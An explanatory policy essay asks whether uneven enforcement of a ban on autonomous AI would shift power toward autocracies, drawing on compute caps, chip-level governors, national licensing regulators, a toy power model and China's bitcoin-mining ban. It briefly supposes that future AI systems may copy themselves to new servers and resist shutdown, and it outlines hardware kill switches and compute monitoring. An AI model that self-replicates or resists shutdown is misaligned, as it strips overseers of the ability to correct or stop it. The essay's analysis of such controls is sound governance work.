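# Would uneven enforcement of a ban on autonomous AI shift power toward autocracies?

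## What a ban on autonomous AI would prohibit, and who would enforce it

If states agreed to ban autonomous artificial intelligence (AI), each would have to enforce the ban on its own territory, and some would do so better than others. One theory is that this unevenness could shift power toward autocracies because they control their firms and citizens more tightly than democracies do. Whether it would depends partly on what the ban prohibits and partly on what enforcement involves, since enforcement includes several tasks that require quite different abilities.

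The ban would prohibit autonomous AI, which pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world without a person approving each step. An example is a program that is told to raise a shop's sales and then writes advertisements, buys ad space and changes prices on its own. Tool AI, which does bounded tasks under human direction, would stay lawful. For example, it drafts an advertisement, and the shopkeeper decides whether to run it.

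### Where the line would run

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre published by the Future of Life Institute, works out one version of the line in some detail. It replaces "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual but rather vague name for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, with three properties that a regulator could look for separately. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take consequential actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, including tasks it wasn't trained for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best.

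He worries little about systems with only one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold outperforms experts at one scientific prediction task but does nothing else. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, was general, but he rates it as neither autonomous nor expert. He sees the acute danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and expertise, and the rules get stricter as a system comes closer to combining them. The rules rely heavily on the "safety case", a developer's documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an agreed level.

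| Type of system | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
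| Also above a cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Such a ban is narrower than the phrase "ban on autonomous AI" suggests. Trading bots and driverless cars would remain legal, and only systems in the last row would be prohibited outright. A system that is strong in all three properties but below the caps would need an approval that Aguirre thinks nobody could honestly earn at present. He would also impose strict liability, under which developers answer for harm whether or not they were at fault, and personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence. He hopes firms would then decline to build such systems at all.

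The two kinds of prohibition would probably be enforced unevenly for different reasons. A cap on computation is the same number in Beijing and Brussels, but a safety case requires judgement, so two national authorities could read the same one in good faith and reach opposite decisions. Much of the room for uneven enforcement therefore lies in the middle rows of the table and exists even if nobody cheats.

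The ban would leave many kinds of AI lawful. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre would keep general "oracles" that answer questions but do not act, superhuman systems for single scientific tasks, and assemblies of smaller systems that people can monitor. For tools with some autonomy, he wants a guarantee on their scope of action, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He concedes that formal guarantees are ambitious. Governments would also keep large AI projects, and he proposes an American programme on the scale of Apollo for secure and controllable AI, partly because he sees such systems as a source of national power. States under the ban would therefore still compete, using tool AI.

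### Why the proposal counts computation

Computation is easier to measure than "generality", and is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers. Aguirre would cap training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about fifty times the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> that the research group Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, and would cap the speed at which a finished system may run at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training cap in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or just under four months. Reporting would be mandatory from much lower levels, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. By his rough conversion, a hundred of the newest Nvidia chips of early 2025, worth about $5 million, reach the lower speed.

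The case for enforceability, which he makes in the chapter *How to not build AGI*, is mostly a case about hardware. Software costs nothing to copy and crosses borders unnoticed, while the chips that train large models are expensive and come through a very narrow supply chain. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority. Each chip can also carry a secret cryptographic key with which it signs messages, and this gives an outside controller (Aguirre's word is "governor") several levers:

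- The governor can time a signed reply from the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the station that sent the query.
- It can license a fixed amount of computation and then withhold the renewal, which shuts the model off.
- It can restrict which other chips a chip may connect to, and so limit the size of a cluster.

By default, the company that sold the chips would govern their use. This could ease the worry about democracies, because even a government with slow courts and few inspectors could enforce the ban if unlicensed chips stopped working. Enforcement would then depend less on the quality of its police than on the quality of the mechanism that disables the chips.

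The argument has two weaknesses. First, a state that can manufacture its own advanced chips can leave the lock out, so the scheme needs every such state to take part. Second, the computation needed to build a dangerous system may fall quickly. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, or roughly a hundredfold over five years. If frontier AI followed the same trend, a system that needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would need about 10<sup>25</sup> in five years, the level at which his scheme requires only a report. He admits that a cap would not stay useful for long at that rate. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, a June 2026 call for a ban on AI far beyond human ability, also warns that the necessary resources may shrink within a few years until nobody can monitor them, and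 that terrorists and other small groups may eventually be able to build such systems.

If that is right, uneven enforcement becomes a bigger problem the longer the ban lasts. At first a government has to watch a handful of companies with enormous data centres, which most competent administrations could manage. Later it has to find small groups with modest equipment, and governments are likely to differ more in how well they do that.

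### A design built on national regulators

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, proposes a three-phase plan in *A Narrow Path*. In the first phase, countries establish domestic laws and institutions intended to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, they set up international bodies to keep those measures from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or secret development. The third phase is scientific work on powerful AI that people can control.

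A companion brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes a national agency that would enforce the ban and issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, cloud providers and data centres would need one to operate above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, and firms would need one to build applications on a licensed model. The agency would automatically approve the third kind if the application added no significant capability. Licensed data centres would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.

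Some prohibitions would apply to models of any size. They cover AI that surpasses people at general tasks, can break out of its designated environment, or improves other AI, as well as any system whose developer cannot show that the system will not use dangerous capabilities. The regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue it under criminal law.

The threshold for data centres is a tenth of the speed at which Aguirre's reporting duty starts, so this regulator would have many more sites to oversee. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralised and categorical than his own scheme, with a single international entity in charge of all frontier development. He also endorses it, though he expects it to need more political will.

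### Policing firms, restraining the state, checking rivals

Both designs leave much of the daily work to national governments. Aguirre writes that governments must stop companies and that agreements between governments must stop governments. He notes that sovereign states could enforce the agreed rules themselves, as they do under many treaties. This enforcement involves three separate tasks.

Domestic enforcement is what a state does to make people and firms on its own territory obey the ban. It targets private actors, which are firms, groups and individuals not acting on a government's orders. A state programme is work that a government orders, funds or knowingly shelters, openly or secretly, and restraining it depends on whether that government is willing. Verification is how states check that other states keep the agreement.

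A government may restrict private AI developers while refusing limits on its own military. In June 2026, American officials in effect limited who could use the Mythos class, the most capable models of the AI company Anthropic, and requested that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes this as a de facto licensing scheme. Washington evidently could make large private developers wait. In November, United Nations talks in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets without human control ended with no binding limits, only a plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Legislation can also treat companies and militaries differently, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024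 does by regulating companies and exempting military AI.

Self-restraint can also succeed where verification hardly exists. Aguirre points out that armies have chosen not to raise cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though no one stopped them and the technology is probably within reach. This is encouraging but may not be a close parallel, because no major power seems to have wanted such soldiers very much. He grants that outsiders have a poor record of stopping a great power from developing something it strongly wants.

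A ban can also fail because governments have no way to verify compliance. After President Trump met President Xi in China in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Even if one government kept the promise, it would have no agreed way to check whether the other had.

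These distinctions expose a gap in the plan for national regulators. ControlAI intends the prohibition to cover everyone, writing in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* that "no private person, company, or government" should seek to develop superintelligence. But the regulator it describes licenses companies. ControlAI asks for an independent American agency outside the Department of Commerce, which might protect the agency from the industry's allies in government. It is unclear whether such an agency could enter a classified military laboratory and shut down a system, and in a state without independent courts it is hard to see who would back a regulator that tried.

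Aguirre's scheme partly addresses the risk that a government could conceal a programme by pressuring its own regulator. In the scheme's last stage, the hardware would report its use directly to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as well as to the custodian of the chips, who reports to the national authorities. To conceal a programme, a government would then need chips outside the system.

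### Power, and the governments in question

Relative power is one state's military, economic and technological capability compared with another's. A ban could therefore shift relative power even if it left every country less capable than it would otherwise have been, as long as some lost more than others. Illegal AI work within a country matters here only if it changes how that country compares with others. In a democracy, such work might increase or reduce the country's capability, depending on who does it and who can use the results.

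Democracy and autocracy are the ends of a range. Democracies differ in how much surveillance their courts allow and how capable their agencies are, and autocracies differ at least as much in how reliably officials carry out the ruler's orders. Most of the evidence on autocracies comes from China, which is unusual in having a huge administration and leading AI companies. Findings about China may not hold for Russia, the Gulf states or a small dictatorship. A country with no large data centre would have no recorded violations even if it did nothing to enforce the ban.

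### The state of the law in late 2026

No ban on autonomous AI was in force at the end of November 2026, and the closest proposals concern superintelligence, a narrower target. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that American lawmakers unveiled a bill on 23 September to prohibit superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. On the same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, was still urging governments to act. VOA reported that two months later Representative Yassamin Ansari was asking Congress for a ban that "can't wait until 2027", while President Trump, at a summit in Shenzhen, rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an example treaty, *An International Agreement to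 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but no state has adopted it. For now, evidence about how unevenly governments would enforce a ban has to come from their record with other prohibitions.

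## How uneven enforcement could move power, and in which direction

No author appears to have set out in full the argument that a ban would favour autocracies. Pieces of it turn up in several places, and a reconstruction from them runs as follows:

1. Autocracies police private actors better than democracies do.
2. Democracies would therefore have more leakage, meaning banned activity by private actors that continues despite domestic enforcement.
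3. Leakage weakens the state where it happens or strengthens that state's rival.
4. So a ban would shift relative power toward autocracies.

The enforcement gap is the difference in leakage between democracies and autocracies. The first two steps are claims that the gap would exist, and the third is a claim that autocracies would gain from it.

The closest thing to a full argument is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay on how AI may change political institutions from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. It describes draft Chinese rules that would require user verification and security reviews for chatbots, and says Western democracies are "unlikely to ever adopt such strict controls over AI". Since AI also spreads faster through private companies than through government offices, the essay predicts "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society".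 But this compares a government with its own citizens, and Washington could lose authority over American companies while the United States as a whole gained on China. The essay also isn't about a ban. *AI pause will likely backfire* does discuss one, and warns that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules, but it doesn't say that this would hurt democracies more than autocracies.

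### Do autocracies police private actors better?

A short forum post, *Is CCP authoritarianism good for building safe AI*, makes a simple case that China can restrain its companies more easily than America can. American companies may do anything the government hasn't banned, it argues, while a Chinese company risks being closed down, or having its people jailed, whatever the written rules allow. The post offers no evidence, but some exists. In 2020 China's securities regulator blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a huge financial company, at the last minute, after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulation. The Party also has committees inside technology firms, a channel that democratic governments lack.

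Both examples come from *Local detours on a narrow path*, which examines whether ControlAI's plan for national regulators would work in Chinese politics and is mostly pessimistic. Stopping one famous company is easier than applying a rule to thousands of obscure ones, and in China the daily work of enforcement falls to local officials whom the system rewards for growth, investment and prestige. A successful laboratory could become their "regional champion", which would give them reasons to delay inspections and filter the information that reaches the regulator. Under the clean-air plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors. The same incentive already exists in AI. According to Lawfare, Chinese municipalities have been competing to subsidise developers, and Beijing was enrolling firms in a computing voucher programme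 in 2026.

The cheating on pollution diminished, however, once the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. Chinese enforcement may therefore be weak by default but strong on the few issues the leadership cares about. The ban could well be one of them if the leadership saw autonomous AI as a threat to its rule.

Even a determined autocracy has trouble finding rare offenders in a large population. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) considers a surveillance system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. A less sensitive system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the real threats. The paper is about dissidents, but a search for small groups running illegal AI would have the same problem. Surveillance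 would therefore give an autocracy only an unreliable advantage once small groups can break the ban, and little advantage while only a few huge data centres matter.

Other evidence on autocratic policing is less direct. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded public dissent in China has kept rising while digital surveillance has deepened. But workers protesting over unpaid wages have a stronger reason to defy the police than most AI developers would. The Institute for Security Studies' *2025 index reveals surging organised crime and weakening defences across Africa* gives a correlation of 0.81 between African countries' resilience to organised crime and their scores on the Democracy Index. More democratic countries there tend to be more resilient, which is the opposite of the pattern the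 argument depends on. However, the figure covers only one continent, and the resilience score includes an indicator for non-state actors, so part of the correlation may come from measuring similar things twice.

Democracies may also be better equipped to enforce a ban than they look. According to the Foundation for American Innovation essay, liberal societies leave much of their surveillance to private organizations, through workplace policies, credit scores and terms of service. Chip sellers would do part of the policing under Aguirre's scheme, and a cloud company can close a customer's account without a warrant.

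Democracies could have more leakage than autocracies even if they policed the ban equally well, because they have more AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that most AI chips are in American data centres. If 1 per cent of activity escaped control everywhere, a country with five times the activity would have five times the leakage. The second premise therefore doesn't depend entirely on the first, and is more likely to be true.

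### What leakage does to the country where it happens

Leakage can begin with a small failure and be very hard to undo. Barnett describes how smuggled chips drop out of the financial and supply-chain records that a government could otherwise use to trace them. Finished models are even easier to move. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models (the numbers that training produces) take up about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of a cheap portable drive. Once somebody publishes or steals the weights, nobody can recall them, and nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

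On its own, the enforcement gap could just as easily favour the democracy, because leakage leaves it with more autonomous AI than the ban allows. It would have engineers with recent experience of building such systems, businesses that quietly profit from them, and a stock of models that the government could seize in an emergency. An autocracy that had enforced the ban strictly would have none of these. Anyone who argues that the democracy would lose power therefore has to explain how the extra AI would cause that loss.

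One way uneven enforcement could shift power is through harm inside countries that enforce the ban weakly. Criminals could use autonomous AI for fraud or to break into computer networks, and badly built systems could cause accidents. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock and Hammond, 2025) warns that if very capable AI spreads quickly to non-state actors, it could undermine states' legitimacy and ability to govern. The harm would shift relative power only if it exceeded the benefits and stayed mostly inside the country. The worst harms probably wouldn't stay there. Barnett argues that catastrophically dangerous AI would threaten the whole world wherever it was built. Future systems may also be able to copy themselves to new servers and resist being shut down. The argument best fits more local harms, such as fraud against one country's banks or tax office.

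Power could also shift through capture, in which a rival state steals, buys or downloads the leaked work. Any government could download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Because the democracy keeps its own copy, capture mainly lets the rival catch up. To pull ahead, the rival would have to capture nearly everything or add something of its own. A rival can also capture work that was never illegal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained a model on the outputs of Western ones, against the terms of use. They also say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote that part of their article, which is a reason to prefer the longer record of controlled exports that reached the Soviet Union and China.

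The last way uneven enforcement could shift power is through what democracies do to close the gap. A democracy worried about leakage might watch its citizens more closely and prosecute more of them. The Foundation for American Innovation essay predicts that governments that see AI as a threat to their sovereignty will be tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". That would be a serious loss of liberty, but it would reduce a democracy's relative power only if it also reduced its capability, for instance because researchers emigrated or investors stayed away. If a democracy became a police state to enforce the ban, power would shift toward autocracy in another sense, because the country would itself have become an autocracy.

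### An invented example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how these mechanisms combine. Suppose that democracy D and autocracy A each start with a power of 100. D has 5 units of leakage and A has 1, which we write as L<sub>D</sub> = 5 and L<sub>A</sub> = 1. The other terms are:

- v, the net value of one unit of leakage to the country where it happens, which is negative if the harm exceeds the benefit;
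- k, the share of D's leakage that A captures;
- S<sub>D</sub> and S<sub>A</sub>, the value of each side's covert state programme;
- c<sub>D</sub> and c<sub>A</sub>, the cost of enforcement to each side.

Each country's power under the ban is then:

D = 100 + v·L<sub>D</sub> + S<sub>D</sub> − c<sub>D</sub>

A = 100 + v·L<sub>A</sub> + k·L<sub>D</sub> + S<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>

The term k·L<sub>D</sub> appears only in A's line because copying a model takes nothing away from D. The term also assumes that each unit of captured work is worth 1 to A, even when loose criminal use makes the same work harmful to D.

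| What we assume, with every other term at zero | D | A | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage benefits its host (v = 1) | 105 | 101 | D by 4 |
| Leakage harms its host (v = −1) | 95 | 99 | A by 4 |
| Leakage benefits its host and A captures half of D's (v = 1, k = 0.5) | 105 | 103.5 | D by 1.5 |
| Leakage benefits its host and A has a covert programme (v = 1, S<sub>A</sub> = 10) | 105 | 111 | A by 6 |
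| Leakage harms its host and A pays heavily for control (v = −1, c<sub>A</sub> = 5) | 95 | 94 | D by 1 |

Democracies leak five times as much as autocracies in both of the top two rows, but the winners are opposite. The enforcement gap alone therefore doesn't determine which way power would move.

For simplicity, the calculation starts both countries with equal power. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* claims that democracies currently have a substantial lead in computing power. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in American policy, but if the claim is right, D should start higher than A. The calculation would then show how the gap between them changes, and A could gain on D without overtaking it.

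### The condition for the autocracy to gain

For A to come out ahead from a level start, its total has to exceed D's. If we cancel the two 100s, move the leakage terms to the right and gather everything else on the left, we get:

k·L<sub>D</sub> + (S<sub>A</sub> − S<sub>D</sub>) + (c<sub>D</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>) > v·(L<sub>D</sub> − L<sub>A</sub>)

The right-hand side is the enforcement gap multiplied by the value of leakage, v. The left-hand side is the sum of what A captures, its advantage in covert state work, and how much more D spends on enforcement than A. If v is negative, so is the right-hand side, and A wins unless D has an offsetting advantage on the left. If v is positive, A needs enough advantage from capture, secret programmes or lower enforcement spending to exceed the right-hand side.

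If v = 1 and there are no state programmes or enforcement costs, the condition becomes 5k > 4. To meet it through capture alone, A would have to capture more than 80 per cent of what leaked in D. That is conceivable if most of the leakage is published models, but much less so if it is secret work inside companies.

Harm that crosses borders makes the condition harder for A to meet. Suppose each unit of leakage also does harm h to the other country. A then loses 5h from D's leakage and D loses h from A's, so v + h replaces v in the condition. With v = −1 and h = 1, both countries end at 94 and the gap has no effect on relative power. This is roughly the situation Barnett fears, in which everyone loses together.

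A government can also usually reduce leakage by spending more on enforcement. If D spends 2 to cut its leakage from 5 to 2, it ends at 96 instead of 95 when leakage is harmful, but at 100 instead of 105 when leakage is beneficial. A government that believed its illegal laboratories were making the country stronger would therefore have little reason to look for them, and a democracy might leak because its leaders prefer it.

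The condition covers both common replies to the argument. The first is that strict control reduces innovation in autocracies. Firms may give up lawful work close to the legal limit for fear that an official will take it for a violation, and the lost innovation is part of c<sub>A</sub>. In the example, the result reverses when c<sub>A</sub> exceeds 4. The second reply is that power depends on state programmes rather than private actors, which concerns S<sub>A</sub> − S<sub>D</sub>. If so, the enforcement gap matters less, but the autocracy could still win by a wide margin through its own programme. In the row where A has a covert programme, D's leakage narrows A's lead. With only 1 unit of leakage, D would stand at 101 and trail by 10 instead of 6.

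### Obedient companies and exempt governments

That row describes selective enforcement, in which a state holds private actors to the ban but exempts or hides its own programme. An autocracy could do this and still have an excellent record of domestic enforcement, because its prosecutors would shut down illegal laboratories and publicise the trials while the government built the same systems in a military facility.

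Dodge and Hochberg think China would join an agreement with something like this in mind. They expect the rule of law to make Americans obey, more or less, while Party members would make sure that the rules were not obeyed in China. This reverses the usual argument, because the democracy is at a disadvantage from enforcing the ban too well. The two arguments conflict over private companies, since Dodge and Hochberg's implies that American firms would mostly comply and Chinese firms might not. They are compatible if only the state cheats, in which case an autocracy could have both less leakage and more banned AI than its rival.

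Barnett suggests that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres that already hold them. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives two examples of who might make it fail: countries that stay outside, and covert state-backed projects in countries that have joined. Neither example is of private actors evading the ban without state support. Barnett thinks secrecy could be difficult because so few researchers can advance the most capable AI that people might notice if they disappeared into a classified programme. Their absence would presumably be easier to hide where the government controls the press.

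Capture also depends on selective enforcement. An autocracy that obeyed the ban could not run autonomous AI leaked from a democracy, though it could perhaps learn something from it for its lawful tools. For k to be large, the government has to be willing to break the agreement itself. A small covert programme could then grow considerably by collecting other countries' illegal work.

In practice, leakage can be hard to distinguish from a state programme. A company that breaks the ban with official tolerance belongs under S, even if nobody in government gave an order. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* reports that China and the United Arab Emirates have data privacy and intellectual property laws but often enforce them laxly because promoting AI takes precedence. They could enforce a ban just as laxly. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Prisoners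 dilemma* (2026) finds that states increasingly use criminal groups as an instrument of power. If such a group ran banned AI, outsiders might be unable to tell whether its government had failed to catch it or had hired it. Democracies can also shelter illegal work.

A covert programme may not be worth having. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state builds only because it fears that others will. If states could trust one another even a little, no state would have an interest in building it, because the danger would fall on the builder too. On this view, S<sub>A</sub> could be zero or negative for the most dangerous systems. The reasoning is weaker for more modest autonomous AI, such as a program that breaks into foreign networks, because a government might use it with little fear of losing control.

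### Which of these terms can anyone estimate?

Leakage is the easiest to estimate. Physical traces of a banned activity are a better measure than court records, because a country that catches many violators may have either a lot of leakage or very good police. China's bans on bitcoin mining and on the ozone-depleting gas CFC-11 are useful for estimating L<sub>A</sub> because violations leave such traces. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe Chinese control as alternating between tightening and abrupt loosening, so a measurement taken during a crackdown would make leakage look lower than it usually is.

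For k, past export controls include cases in which a rival obtained restricted technology, but the share it obtained is rarely known because nobody knows how much it failed to obtain. Studies of Chinese firms under tighter regulation can roughly estimate part of c<sub>A</sub>. On the democratic side, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that outside safety audits and location checks on chips would add "maybe another 1%" to the burden of current bills, but those measures are much lighter than a ban. S is visible mainly in hindsight, usually after a defector talks or a regime falls, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

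v is the hardest term to estimate because no country has yet had to deal with autonomous AI that it had outlawed. Its sign probably also depends on which systems evade the ban. An illegal system that speeds up chip design would strengthen the country that failed to stop it, but one that mostly steals pensioners' savings would not.

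## China's ban on bitcoin mining, 2021 to 2025

China's ban on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for an autocracy outlawing a private use of computers that consumes a lot of electricity. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. Whoever guesses right adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared ledger and earns new bitcoin. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10<sup>18</sup> guesses.

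Outsiders can roughly count the machines, so the ban gives at least a crude estimate of L<sub>A</sub>, the leakage in an autocracy.

### What Beijing banned, and why

On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He called for efforts to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". The State Council's account, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), lists this among several financial risks. In September the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, published a more detailed notice, summarised in Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The commission banned new mining projects and public funding for them, forbade power companies to supply miners, and classed the industry as one "to be eliminated". It cited mining's energy use and carbon emissions, and added that mining contributed little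 to the economy. The central bank, the People's Bank of China, dealt with trading separately in its *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, citing fraud, gambling and money laundering.

Dangerous coal mining may have prompted the leadership to act. A person who attended high-level meetings told Bloomberg that bitcoin miners' demand for electricity had led coal producers to reopen idle pits without permission, and that fatal accidents had risen (*What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?*, Fortune, 2021). One reopened pit in Xinjiang flooded with 21 people inside. The account rests on anonymous sources, but it fits the official emphasis on energy. It would also explain why Beijing acted in 2021, after years in which it had only discouraged the industry while poorer regions welcomed miners for the revenue.

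Officials relied heavily on electricity prices and paperwork to enforce the ban. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), a notice about no-mining pledges, required the city's data-centre operators to inspect their own sites and sign a promise not to mine. Operators who broke the promise faced higher power prices and a mark on their public credit record. China Daily reported in November 2021 that national planners had named state-owned entities as a particular target, so some of the mining was evidently happening within the state.

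### The share that fell to zero and came back

The best public record of what happened comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its figures appear in Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*; Rauchs (2021), *Geographic shift*; and the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last column below shows the whole network's hashrate, calculated by dividing a country's hashrate by its share of the total.

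| Month | China's share | US share | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | not given |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | not given |
| August 2021 | 0% (also in July) | 35.40% | about 121 EH/s |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | not given | about 137 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | 37.84% | about 188 EH/s |

China had already lost much of its share of bitcoin mining before the ban, so the ban can't explain the whole decline. The crackdown's effect is clearest in the world's total hashrate, which fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021. The total recovered to 193.64 EH/s by 21 December, almost its level before the ban, and reached a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022.

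The country shares are based on where miners appear to be. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' machines and split the earnings, and four pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) told the Cambridge researchers where their miners' connections came from. In the first release, these pools covered only about 37 per cent of the network. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Frankfurt counts as German. In August 2021 the data showed Germany and Ireland with more than 9 per cent of world mining between them, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence for growing activity in either country.

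The zero reported for July and August was therefore probably false. Rauchs had accepted it in October 2021 because the network had lost 38 per cent of its hashrate in June, roughly what China had been contributing. But reaching the September figure from zero would have required adding 30.47 EH/s of mining in China within a month, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance later judged that nobody could find or build so many hidden sites that quickly. It concluded that a sizeable share of Chinese miners had kept working, using foreign connections to hide their location, and had stopped hiding it once the initial alarm passed.

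The totals support this. The network grew by only about 16 EH/s between August and September. Even if all of that growth was in China, either the pools had recorded more than 14 EH/s of the Chinese total in other countries a month earlier, or miners had shipped many machines back into a country that had just banned mining.

The shutdown was still real. A disguised connection changes a miner's apparent country but not the network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from how quickly new batches of transactions appear. Most Chinese mines probably did shut down in late June, and many then restarted or moved.

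By a rough calculation, illegal mining in China seven months into the ban was running at more than half the level of the lawful industry it replaced. In January 2021 the United States had 15.74 EH/s, or 10.55 per cent of the network, which puts the total at 149 EH/s. If the network was about the same size in April, China's 46 per cent came to about 69 EH/s. In January 2022 China had nearly 40 EH/s, about 30 per cent more than in September, even though its share of the world total had fallen slightly. Enforcement would have to have been much more effective than this to support the argument that autocracies police private actors well.

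### Could Beijing not stop the mining, or did it not try?

Mining continued in China long after the first crackdown. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of the Bitcoin network's hashrate at 14.1 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, or about 145 exahashes per second (EH/s), third behind the United States and Russia. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put it at 12.2 per cent, or about 115 EH/s, in the third quarter of 2026.

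Part of the fall from 21 per cent in the Cambridge data may come from a change of method. According to *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of the software that runs on them. Its owner, Luxor, also sells services to miners. Even so, 145 EH/s is about twice the estimate for China before the ban. Electricity use need not have doubled, because newer machines make more guesses per unit of power.

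Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, estimates that 100 EH/s of the equipment typical in Xinjiang draws between 1.3 and 1.63 gigawatts. At that rate, China's 145 EH/s would need around 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. In 2022 the Cambridge researchers described small, scattered sites, often with their own electricity supply. It is harder to explain how sites like these could use 2 gigawatts unnoticed, and it seems likely that many officials knew about the mining.

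TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) also reports that the authorities appear to have tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as the operators kept quiet, and Harper says that favouritism toward people close to the Party allowed some mining to continue. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites industry sources who said that brokers were shipping large batches of machines into the region, though the magazine could not confirm this. It also reports rumours of police raids there. These trade-press reports rely on unnamed people in the business, who may have reasons to portray mining in China as safe or unsafe.

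An inspection in December 2025 gives a better idea of what Beijing could do when it chose to enforce the ban. Inspectors arrived in Xinjiang after some operators had been showing off their mines on social media. Jack Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, claimed that the network had lost about 100 EH/s and that at least 400,000 machines in China had shut down. If so, China would have lost more than two-thirds of its mining in a few days. TheEnergyMag checked the claim against the hashrate of individual pools and found that the largest losses were in pools serving North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut their power use. Only one pool of Chinese origin remained well below its earlier hashrate, by about 20 EH/s.

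Later figures favour the lower estimate. Philpot puts China at 120 EH/s in March 2026, 25 EH/s less than in the last quarter of 2025. Some of that decline must be due to a fall in the price of bitcoin, which was pushing machines offline everywhere. But the lower estimate may miss some short closures. According to TheEnergyMag, some miners may have switched off voluntarily while the inspectors were around and come back afterwards.

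In 2021 the central government was clearly trying to end mining, and a large part of the industry survived by hiding. By 2025 its survival depended more on officials ignoring it, though it isn't clear how senior those officials were. In February 2026 eight Chinese authorities issued a new notice on virtual currencies. It still orders the inspection and closure of existing mines (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42*), so the central government had apparently not eliminated mining or given up on doing so.

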